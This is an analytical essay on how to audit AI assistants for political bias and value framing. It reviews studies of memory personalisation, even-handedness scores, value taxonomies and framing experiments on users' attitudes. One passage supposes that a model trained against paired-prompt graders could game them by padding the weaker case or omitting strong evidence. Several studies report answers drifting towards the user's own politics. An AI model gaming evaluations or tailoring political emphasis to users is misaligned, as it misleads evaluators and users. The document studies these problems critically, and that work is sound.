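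OpenAI fairly objected that Convovo had tested its model through a developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Consumer products add standing instructions, search tools and memory to the underlying model, and Anthropic says that Claude.ai's instructions explicitly cover political neutrality. Testing through the developer interface makes sense for a company building its own product on the model, but finding out what ordinary users read requires testing the product they use.

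Answers also change over time. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a project that asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every trait except "incompetent", and associated Harris more with "charismatic" and "compassionate". Because an audit describes one version of an assistant over one period, the assessor should record the version and the period.

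### Varying who asks

The simplest way to vary a user's politics is to state them in the question. The MIT researchers added phrases such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" and found that these swayed the models' answers to varying degrees. An assessor can also put the information in the assistant's memory or the user's custom instructions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) examined how ChatGPT's answers differ with the political orientation it infers from these two sources.

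A one-line profile of an invented user is easy to control but poorly imitates someone who has talked to ChatGPT for two years. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, used real accounts instead. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

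Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which had drawn on the user's memory.

The researchers asked twice under each setting, which let them separate the effect of memory from ordinary randomness. For example, if two memory-off answers differ by 0.5 points on average, and a memory-on answer differs from a memory-off answer by 0.6 points, memory accounts for only 0.1 points. The measured effect was about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory on also moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party.

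These averages are small, but some individual answers changed a lot. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. Memory moved the Ohio answer towards the user's party, but the judges also rated it as more balanced, so a shift towards the user isn't always a shift away from neutrality.

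The judges found outright endorsements in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised, because they found no substantial differences in sources or tone. Tameez (2026), in Nieman Lab, quotes their finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The researchers inferred the role of emphasis by ruling out other explanations, and labelling the answers for values would test it directly.

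The researchers call their analysis preliminary. It may understate personalisation, because a model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. Since they compared ChatGPT with itself, their results don't show whether the memory-off answers already leaned towards one party. Another team, at MIT, is studying chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms and told Hsu that it was too early for definitive conclusions about systematic bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

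### Asking for both sides

Paired prompts make the same request for each side of a dispute. For example, an assessor could ask for one essay arguing that a city should install more cameras and another arguing that it should not, then compare their length, evidence and tone. Each essay is the baseline for the other, so the assessor does not need to find a neutral text for comparison.

Anthropic tests its models with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. An AI grader judges whether the model helps both sides equally well, whether it acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses. A model that defended one position in three full paragraphs and the other in a few bullet points would do badly.

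Paired essays work less well when the two sides' best arguments are of different kinds. Supporters of the cameras can cite the 15% fall in car thefts, while the opponents' best argument is probably a principle, that people should be free to walk around their city without being watched. A good pair of essays would therefore contain more numbers on one side, and a grader looking for equal evidence might mark it down. A model trained to pass might pad the weaker case or leave out the best evidence for the stronger one. If one side is wrong about the facts, equally convincing essays would mislead people.

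A pair of essays can also look balanced when both appeal to the same value. For example, the essay for cameras might argue that they deter thieves, while the essay against might argue that they give residents a false sense of safety. Both essays appeal to safety, and neither mentions privacy. Essays written on request also show only prompted framing. To learn about default framing, the assessor has to add an open question, such as "Should the city install more cameras?", and count the values that come up.

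An audit's results also depend on the grader's standards. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares the company's Claude grader with OpenAI's GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 passed some pairs of answers that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer merely said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive. The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4, so its apparent even-handedness depended heavily on which grader was used.

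### The scores companies publish

Anthropic's published scores for even-handedness have risen to near the maximum:

| Date | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

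The October figure appears in The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site. According to the article, the Anthropic pages consulted for it give no pair count, grader or margin of error for the figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 makes the more modest claim that the model is "slightly more even-handed on political prompts" than Opus 5.

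The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 mirror-image pairs, with a judge from outside Anthropic. The judge found Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A score of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 82% to 98%. The test mildly supports Anthropic's result, but it has too few pairs to distinguish 99% from 90%.

OpenAI doesn't use pairs. GPT-5 grades single answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, on five kinds of behaviour:

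- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

In October 2025, OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and about 30% less bias for its then-new GPT-5 models. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones. The bias was mostly personal opinion, one-sided coverage or amplification.

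OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If political questions made up 5% of the total, the rate among answers to them could be as high as 0.2%, which is still low. But grading answers one at a time can miss a slight lean that recurs across many of them.

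Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and instead tests for five behaviours. Outsiders can at least check for listed behaviours, whereas people would probably dispute a general definition of bias. The more serious gap for anyone assessing framing is that the list does not include emphasising one value over others. An answer that presented both parties' views on the border entirely in terms of security might pass the tests.

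### Counting values in Claude's conversations

An assessor has to count the values an assistant expresses to find such a lean. The method for real conversations comes largely from Anthropic's *Values in the wild* (2025), which found 3,307 values in Claude's side of 308,210 conversations on subjective matters. Helpfulness (23.4%), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%) were the most common. Three quarters of the values, including "national security", each appeared less than 0.04% of the time.

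A list that long is hard to compare across assistants. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. It then sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, about 5,000 for each combination of three models and the 20 languages most common on Claude.ai. Claude marked each value as present or absent in every conversation.

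The researchers then looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies that Claude labelled "warm" were often also labelled "encouraging", and less often "rigorous". The researchers used a statistical technique called dimensionality reduction to summarise these patterns as four axes, each running from one group of values to another. A model's position on an axis is the average over its conversations, measured in standard deviations (SD) from the overall mean.

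| Axis | Typical values | Models furthest apart | Languages furthest apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Sonnet 4.6 (0.14 SD towards deference), Opus 4.7 (0.24 SD towards caution) | Arabic, English |
| Warmth or rigor | Encouragement; accuracy | Sonnet 4.6 (0.17 SD towards warmth), Opus 4.7 (towards rigor) | Hindi and Arabic, English and Russian |
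| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | Opus 4.7 (0.23 SD towards depth), Sonnet 4.6 (0.14 SD towards brevity) | English, Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Honesty; results | Opus 4.7 (towards candor), Opus 4.6 (towards execution) | Dutch, Indonesian |

The largest gap between models with published figures is 0.38 standard deviations, between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on deference and caution. If positions follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time. Anthropic calls the differences small compared with the variation between conversations. Languages differed most on warmth and rigor and on candor and execution.

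People bring different problems to different models, and may ask about different things in Hindi than in English. The researchers therefore controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed, which makes it more likely that the remaining differences come from Claude. The controls also remove some differences an assessor may care about. If speakers of one language mention family duty more often and Claude mirrors them, they will read more appeals to family duty, but the controlled comparison leaves that difference out. An audit should report results both with and without the controls. Claude also produced the labels, so part of the gap between languages could come from how it labels Hindi rather than how it answers in Hindi.

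The main limitation for assessing political framing is that the axes mostly describe manner, such as warmth, rigor, depth and brevity. Claude can present street cameras as a question of safety or of privacy whether its answer is warm or rigorous, short or long. The four axes account for only 15% of the variation in Claude's values, and an assistant could shift its emphasis from freedom to security without moving along any of them. "Caution" comes closest to a political value because it includes harm reduction, but it mostly describes how Claude handles risky requests.

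An assistant's manner can still influence people. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, two users ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. The researchers did not measure any effects on users.

### Comparing assistants with human writers

Anthropic compared versions of Claude with each other, which can't reveal a lean that all of them share. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*. They took 60 human debates, each on a different topic, from a collection of Chinese debating competitions, and had four general-purpose models and a specialised debating system argue the same topics. The generated debates matched the human ones in language, number of turns and approximate length. Software then split each speech into arguments and divided each argument's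 weight among Schwartz's ten values.

The AI debates covered slightly more values, with 5.4 to 5.6 of the ten reaching at least 5% of the weight, compared with 4.9 in the human debates. The difference was larger within single speeches. Li and colleagues measured it by entropy:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

Here P(v) is the share of a speech's weight that falls on value v. Entropy is 0 when a speech appeals to a single value and rises as the weight spreads across more values. Human speeches averaged 1.25 and AI speeches 1.47 to 1.55. Assuming natural logarithms, these averages are equivalent to spreading the weight evenly across about 3.5 values in human speeches and 4.3 to 4.7 in AI speeches. The gap remained after Li and colleagues controlled for length, vocabulary and repetition.

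Li and colleagues showed debates to 120 members of university debating teams without identifying the source of each debate. When a pair included a human debate, the judges chose it as the one with the more focused set of values 74% of the time. But they rated GPT-5.4 highest for how clearly it expressed values.

These results are somewhat at odds with the idea that an assistant reduces every issue to one value. However, the speeches were prompted framing, since each speaker had to argue an assigned side, and a model answering an open question may behave differently. Labelling errors may also explain some of the spread, because the software assigned too many values more often than too few. Li and colleagues don't treat either pattern as better. Spreading an argument over many values could make it unfocused or more inclusive.

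The comparison is easier when the assistant is summarising a text, because the source provides a baseline. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) tested five families of models on summarisation and fact-checking. On average, the models changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases, for example by making a mixed text sound positive, and emphasised material from the earlier parts of the text in 10.12% of cases. People were also 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the original.

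A summary can preserve a text's sentiment while changing which values it emphasises. For example, a summary of a report on cameras could be just as favourable as the report but replace its concern for cost with a concern for safety. Every summary leaves something out, so it would help to know how often human summarisers change the sentiment. The rise in purchases may also be partly due to the summaries being shorter than the reviews they replace.

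### No baseline is neutral

For most questions, an assistant isn't summarising anything, and the assessor has to choose a baseline. Any text will stress some considerations over others, so the choice can decide the verdict. Suppose an assistant appeals to security in 30% of its sentences about street cameras. These invented figures show how it compares with four other texts:

| Baseline text | Sentences appealing to security | Assistant's difference |
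| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil-liberties group's guide | 10% | +20 points |
| Encyclopedia article | 22% | +8 points |
| Local newspaper reports | 33% | −3 points |
| Police briefing paper | 45% | −15 points |

An assessor could report that the assistant either overemphasises or neglects security, depending on which respectable source they compare it with. Researchers have compared GPT-4o's writing with Wikipedia's, but even an encyclopedia, seemingly the safest choice, reflects its editors' decisions about what to put first. The example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero on OpenAI's own bias test.

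One reply is to use several baselines, including texts from each side of the dispute. If the assistant appealed to security more often than even the police do, its emphasis would be hard to call ordinary. In the table it falls between the newspaper and the encyclopedia, so its emphasis is within the range of common texts. The assessor has to choose the baselines before seeing the results, and three texts by similar people would be little better than one.

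Another reply is to let people on opposing sides judge. The assessor could recruit supporters and opponents of the cameras, hide where each text came from, and ask whether it presents their side's case as they would. Partisans tend to see even balanced reports as biased against them, so complaints from both sides don't prove that an answer is fair. Comparing how the same people rate the assistant's text and the baseline texts is more informative. The Princeton audit's two AI judges are not a substitute for this, because even models from different companies, as these were, can lean the same way.

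The assessor can also report differences without calling them "bias". Li and colleagues, for example, report that AI debates spread their appeals over more values, but they don't call this a fault. Readers can check a claim such as "eight points more security appeals than the encyclopedia", and its truth doesn't depend on what they think of the encyclopedia. Someone still has to judge whether eight points is too many.

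The choice of baseline matters much less for measuring change. If an update raises the share of the assistant's sentences that appeal to security from 30% to 42%, the difference from the encyclopedia goes from +8 to +20 points and the difference from the police briefing goes from −15 to −3, an increase of 12 points in both cases.

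## Testing whether a value frame alone changes users' attitudes

Researchers must randomly assign people to differently framed answers and compare their attitudes to find out whether the emphases an audit detects change what users think. Several teams have done this with AI-written text, and most found that attitudes shifted. It is much less clear that framing caused the shift, because the versions usually also differed in their arguments or conclusions, as did the news stories in earlier framing experiments.

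### An experiment that would isolate the value

Suppose every participant reads an answer about street cameras with the same four checked facts and the same three consequences: fewer stolen cars, a record of where residents walk, and less money for road repairs. Only the value and the conclusion in the closing sentence vary.

| Value | No conclusion | For the cameras | Against the cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
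| Safety | "The city has to decide how to keep people safe." | "To keep people safe, the city should install the cameras." | "To keep people safe, the city should reject the cameras." |
| Freedom | "The city has to decide how to keep people free." | "To keep people free, the city should install the cameras." | "To keep people free, the city should reject the cameras." |

A seventh group reads the facts and consequences with no closing sentence. Suppose this neutral group's average support for the cameras is 4.3 on a seven-point scale, and the other groups' averages (also invented) are as follows:

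| Value | No conclusion | For the cameras | Against the cameras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Freedom | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

Naming safety instead of freedom increases support by 0.2 points regardless of the answer's conclusion, and this is the effect of the value. The effect of advocacy is larger, since recommending the cameras produces 0.5 points more support than recommending against them, regardless of the value named. A researcher who compared only the safety answer for the cameras with the freedom answer against them would find a difference of 0.7 points. Attributing the whole difference to framing would overstate the effect of the value more than threefold.

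The column without a conclusion matters most for default framing, because assistants seldom tell users what to support. The other columns show whether a value has the same effect whichever side invokes it, but they are harder to write. For example, "To keep people free, the city should install the cameras" sounds odd without a reason, such as that fear of theft stops people from going out. Adding a reason to only one version would introduce a new argument. The researcher can avoid this by including the reasons for all four combinations in the body of every version.

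Someone should check the versions before any participant reads them. *Framing Matters* (2026) describes rewriting moral dilemmas to stress one of Schwartz's values, then scoring each rewrite on whether it keeps the scenario intact, how strong the framing is, whether it preserves the facts and whether it stays neutral about what to do. One dilemma originally opened with the possible sacrifice of a child to prevent a disaster. The version that stresses security opens with the disaster, which "threatens to extinguish human civilization". That version got full marks, although a reader might feel it leans towards the sacrifice. For texts about street cameras, supporters and opponents of the cameras could do the scoring together.

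If participants talk to a chatbot instead of reading a fixed text, the neutral group needs a conversation too. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports an experiment on how discussing policy proposals with models such as GPT-5 changes people's views. Six of its twelve topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, and the experiment included a control condition partly because merely talking to a chatbot could have taught participants something about chatbots. A live chatbot writes something different for each person, so researchers also have to check the transcripts for extra facts. It seems sensible to test fixed texts before conversations.

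Finally, the researcher should measure participants' attitudes both before and after they read the answer. People's opinions about cameras vary far more than one answer is likely to shift them, and the first measurement lets the researcher account for much of that variation. Many researchers have avoided asking twice because they feared participants would stick to their first answer or guess the study's purpose. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found that asking beforehand made estimates much more precise without biasing them. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* reports a partial replication with six classic experiments and 13,163 US adults. Taking the first measurement a few days earlier, among unrelated questions, should reduce any remaining risk.

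### Changing only the words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used a similar design to study a different question, whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Participants read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants gave their views on matters such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether it will replace human workers.

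The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for both technologies, the results favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other.

A finding of no effect is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. Hou and colleagues therefore gave another group articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. That group's view of AI's impact on society became clearly less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. The group also lost confidence in safety testing, but this result is weaker because the questions on testing differed before and after reading. An experiment on value frames should include a similar group, for instance one that reads a strong argument against the cameras that includes new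 evidence. If that argument changes people's attitudes and the value frame doesn't, the researcher can rule out inattention as the explanation.

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, found a similar contrast between wording and substance. In their first experiment, 179 US Republicans read opinion headlines from the liberal channel MSNBC. A language model had replaced emotive words in some of the headlines with milder ones. These edits did not affect how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or how willing participants were to consider the views in them. In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue itself, and conservatives' ratings rose on all three measures. But reframing a headline can change what it claims. The experiments also measured attitudes to the news, and a conservative who trusts a headline more may still disagree with it.

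Feroz and Kunst also had six OpenAI models play the participants. All six predicted that swapping the emotive words would work. An assessor therefore shouldn't use simulated readers in place of people, even though they are much cheaper.

Neither team varied the value frame. A value frame could have more influence than a change of style, because "security" and "freedom" name reasons for a policy, while "think" and "mechanisms" do not. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a difference an audit can detect in a text will also affect its readers.

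### GPT-4o's history summaries and Wikipedia

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on default framing. In the study, 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and of the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. GPT-4o wrote a default version in the role of "a historian and teacher", as well as versions with a liberal and a conservative framing. The researchers describe all of them as factually accurate.

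After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Effect size d compared with Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default framing | 3.57 | 0.14 |
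| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant. The two opposing frames differed by a d of about 0.4, within the range expected from the older framing experiments. Default framing had half the effect of deliberate liberal framing, even though the model had not been told to take a side.

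Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. That is a strong description of a 0.1-point change that happens to cross 3.5. The average would change by the same amount if one reader in ten moved by one point and the rest did not move. Karell's own summary in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) is that the effects "are modest but could compound" for people who often use chatbots for facts. The experiment measured only one sitting, so the claim about compounding is conjecture.

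The estimate of 0.14 for default framing is also imprecise. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 478 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.27. The true effect could be negligible or as large as that of the deliberate liberal framing.

The results by readers' own politics add to the uncertainty:

| Framing | Liberal readers | Moderate readers | Conservative readers |
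| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Liberal | +0.205 | +0.177 | +0.190 |
| Conservative | Not significant | Not significant | −0.173 |

These figures are points on the five-point scale. Default framing had a significant effect overall but not on any single group of readers. Each group is smaller than the whole sample, so an effect of 0.1 points is harder to detect within it. But Shu and colleagues also report moderate Bayesian support for the absence of an effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect on everyone together. The evidence for an effect of liberal framing is stronger, because it moved all three groups by about the same amount.

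Conservative framing influenced mainly readers who already shared that outlook, as earlier work on value match would predict, while the effect of liberal framing did not depend on whether readers shared its outlook. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write conservatively may have conflicted with GPT-4o's own leanings. If that made the conservative summaries less convincing, the asymmetry comes from the model's writing rather than from differences between liberal and conservative readers.

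A major strength of the study as a test of value framing is that it used text a model wrote without any instruction to persuade. But accurate summaries can still select different facts. If one summary explains why the workers went on strike and another describes how the strike disrupted the city, their readers receive different information. The study also used liberal and conservative frames, which each combine several values, so the result can't be attributed to a particular value such as equality or order. Participants gave their opinions only after reading, which doesn't bias the comparison under random assignment but makes the estimate less precise.

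The most important limitation is that the effect on readers was tested with only two events, a strike and a student movement. Both were protests by movements on the left, and GPT-4o's default framing might have had a different effect in a summary of a tax revolt. In further tests, GPT-4o tended to write liberal-framed summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. Those tests support a general claim about the model's writing, but not about its effect on readers.

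### Two chatbots on the defence budget

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether value framing alone can change a policy preference. In 2024, they had 336 Americans rate their preference for defence spending from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase), exchange at least six messages with one of three chatbots, and rate it again.

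| Chatbot | Participants | Average change | Standard deviation of the changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decrease | 99 | −0.444 | 1.136 |
| Neutral | 123 | −0.252 | 1.135 |
| Increase | 116 | +0.181 | 1.100 |

(The groups in this table add up to 338, two more than the stated total.)

Support fell by 0.444 points in the "decrease" group, a statistically significant drop. But it also fell by 0.252 points in the neutral group, and the difference of 0.19 between the groups was not significant (p = 0.41). Without the neutral group, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the "decrease" chatbot. The "increase" group's support hardly changed, but its change was 0.43 points above the neutral group's, a significant difference (p = 0.009). According to the paper's abstract, people exposed to the value-framed chatbots changed their choices significantly relative to the neutral group, but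 the paper's own comparisons support this only for the "increase" chatbot.

The instructions given to the chatbots are a bigger problem. Wise and colleagues told one chatbot to "persuasively convince the user to decrease the military budget" and the other to convince the user to increase it. Both were also told to use fiscal conservatism, the value of careful public spending, without naming it. The first was to talk about lower deficits, and the second about supporting essential spending and avoiding excessive cuts. The paper describes pacifism as one of its frames, but neither instruction mentions it.

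The two chatbots therefore argued for opposite conclusions from the same value. The equivalent in the camera experiment would be to compare "To keep people safe, the city should install the cameras" with "To keep people safe, the city should reject the cameras". A difference in attitudes between those two groups would measure the effect of advocacy. To measure the effect of the value, Wise and colleagues would have needed two chatbots that argued for the same budget from different values, or that discussed it in terms of different values without recommending anything.

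The facts probably varied as well. According to the paper, all three chatbots gave the same accurate budget information, but the published instructions list no facts, and the chatbots generated their replies during the conversations. The "decrease" chatbot talked about education and health care, while the "increase" chatbot talked about jobs and technology. One liberal participant who moved from 3 to 6 afterwards mentioned job creation and the security of trade routes, so new arguments seem to have influenced the change.

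People who left the study may have affected the results too. The researchers recruited 514 participants and excluded 178 who had connection problems, sent fewer than six messages or didn't finish the survey. If people who disliked a chatbot's arguments were more likely to give up, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

### Did the chatbots backfire?

Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people whose politics clashed with the chatbot's position moved away from it. By their count, this happened to about a third of the conservatives who talked to the "decrease" chatbot and just over half of the liberals who talked to the "increase" one. They suggest that backfire may be more common with value framing than with factual corrections. But some people give a different answer the second time anyway, so the right comparison is with the share of people who moved the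 same way after the neutral conversation.

| Participants | Chatbot | Moved against it | Moved the same way with the neutral chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatives | Decrease | 12 of 35 (34.3%) | 9 of 35 (25.7%) |
| Liberals | Increase | 7 of 62 (11.3%) | 9 of 68 (13.2%) |
| Moderates | Decrease | 3 of 18 (16.7%) | 6 of 19 (31.6%) |
| Moderates | Increase | 6 of 20 (30.0%) | 2 of 19 (10.5%) |

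Among conservatives, the difference is three people, which could easily be chance. Among liberals, a slightly smaller share moved away from the "increase" position after talking to the "increase" chatbot than after talking to the neutral one. The largest gap in the direction of backfire is among moderates who talked to the "increase" chatbot, but it is a difference between six people and two, and the theory is about people with opposing values.

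The claim that the chatbot backfired with over half of liberals comes from counting the 32 of 62 (51.6%) whose rating did not change. By that measure, the neutral chatbot would have done worse, since 73.5% of liberals kept their rating after talking to it. Some of the 32 argued fiercely with their chatbot, and those already at the bottom of the scale could not have moved lower. The experiment may therefore have missed some backfire among liberals, but it doesn't show that any occurred.

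Even these counts may be unreliable. In the neutral group, 24 people raised their rating and 17 lowered it, yet the average fell by a quarter of a point. The 17 would have to have lowered their ratings by about three points each on an eight-point scale. Drops that large are possible, but surprising after a conversation designed to be balanced. An error in the counts or the averages could also explain the discrepancy.

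### When a moral principle brings its own verdict

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, found much larger effects with a similar mixture. One of their chatbots reasoned from moral rules, such as not harming people, and the other from the best overall outcome. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged each one straight afterwards. The two groups differed in how strongly they leaned towards rules (d = 0.90) and towards outcomes (d = 0.98). When they judged the dilemmas again two weeks later without the chatbot, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

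In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better outcome. The rule-based principle counts against the act and the outcome-based principle counts in favour of it, so each chatbot's principle implied an answer. Participants who simply took the chatbot's advice on those dilemmas would have appeared to adopt its principle.

The second experiment, with 274 people, partly addresses this. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory vaccination and firearm restrictions. The rule-based chatbot strengthened participants' leaning towards rules, which was associated with less agreement with 10 of the 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no such indirect effect on any policy. This is suggestive evidence that a principle can carry over to new questions, but it depends on a statistical model of what caused what.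 The control group also did not use a chatbot, so part of any difference may come from having a long conversation about ethics.

### Search summaries of benefits and harms

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested a kind of AI text that people often see without asking for it. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Four of the five groups also saw a GPT-4o summary of about 100 words, which described either the benefits or the harms and appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

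Attitudes shifted in the direction of the summary people read. On a six-point scale, they averaged 3.81 after a summary of benefits, 3.43 without a summary and 3.05 after a summary of harms. Compared with no summary, the effect size was 0.25 for benefits and −0.27 for harms. Summaries of harms also shifted what people intended to do (−0.21) and their views on policy (−0.23), while summaries of benefits had no significant effect on either.

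Xu and colleagues call their summaries "benefit-framed" and "harm-framed", but the two kinds present different arguments. The favourable summary of raw milk says that it may protect children from asthma and allergies. The unfavourable one says that it can carry *E. coli* and cause kidney failure. Neither includes the other's points. The value did not clearly vary either, since most points on both sides were about health. The experiment also included false information, which the researchers corrected afterwards for participants who had seen it.

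Xu and colleagues defend their study by pointing out that the summaries drew only on the search results, which the control group also saw, so every group had access to the same information. That makes the study a better test of emphasis than one that gives each group a different article. But participants spent about a minute and a half on the page and may not have read all twelve results. Many may have learned about asthma or kidney failure only because the summary mentioned it.

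The comparison between the two positions comes closest to testing emphasis alone. The summary had the same wording and the same surrounding results whether it was at the top or in the middle of the page. Moving it to the top increased its effect on attitudes by d = 0.17 for harms, which was significant, and by d = 0.10 for benefits, which was not. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy views. So prominence alone can have some influence, although position on a page is a cruder form of emphasis than the choice of a value.

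### What the three main studies establish together

Set against the isolating design, the history, defence and search experiments each lack something essential:

| Requirement | Shu and colleagues | Wise and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same facts in every version | Accurate, but free to differ | Not ensured | Same search results, but different facts in the summaries |
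| Value varied on its own | No, whole ideologies | No, same value for both sides | No, mostly health on both sides |
| Conclusion separate from value | No | No | No |
| Neutral comparison | Wikipedia | Neutral chatbot | Page without a summary |
| Attitudes before and after | After only | Both | After only |

Together, the three studies show that AI-written text on a public issue can shift people's stated attitudes within minutes, usually by a small amount. This can happen without a conversation, and also without an instruction to persuade, since GPT-4o's default summaries had an effect. None of the studies shows that emphasising one value instead of another changes attitudes when the facts and the conclusion stay the same.

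That gap is not evidence that value frames do nothing. In the older experiments, a frame often worked by changing how much weight people gave to a consideration, and there is no obvious reason this should stop when a machine writes the text. The tests of wording alone suggest that the effect could be very small, but they didn't involve values. The earlier estimate of d between 0 and 0.2 therefore still seems reasonable.

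Despite this gap, the history study bears directly on whether an assistant's default answers influence people, because users receive the facts, arguments and emphasis together. But no experiment of this kind has tested whether the emphasis on a value causes that influence, or whether rewriting a closing sentence would reduce it.

### How many people and how many issues

The sample sizes given earlier, for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the 5% significance level, come from this formula for the number of people in each of two equal groups:

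n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Xu and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect a d of 0.20, which agrees with the formula.

| Comparison | d | People needed per group | People in the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
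| Default summary and Wikipedia (Shu and colleagues) | 0.14 | About 800 | About 478 per group |
| "Increase" and neutral chatbots (Wise and colleagues) | 0.39 | About 105 | 116 and 123 |
| "Decrease" and neutral chatbots (Wise and colleagues) | 0.17 | About 550 | 99 and 123 |

With 478 people per group, the history study had only about a 58% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. Experiments with so little power tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. A researcher repeating the study should therefore plan for an effect smaller than 0.14.

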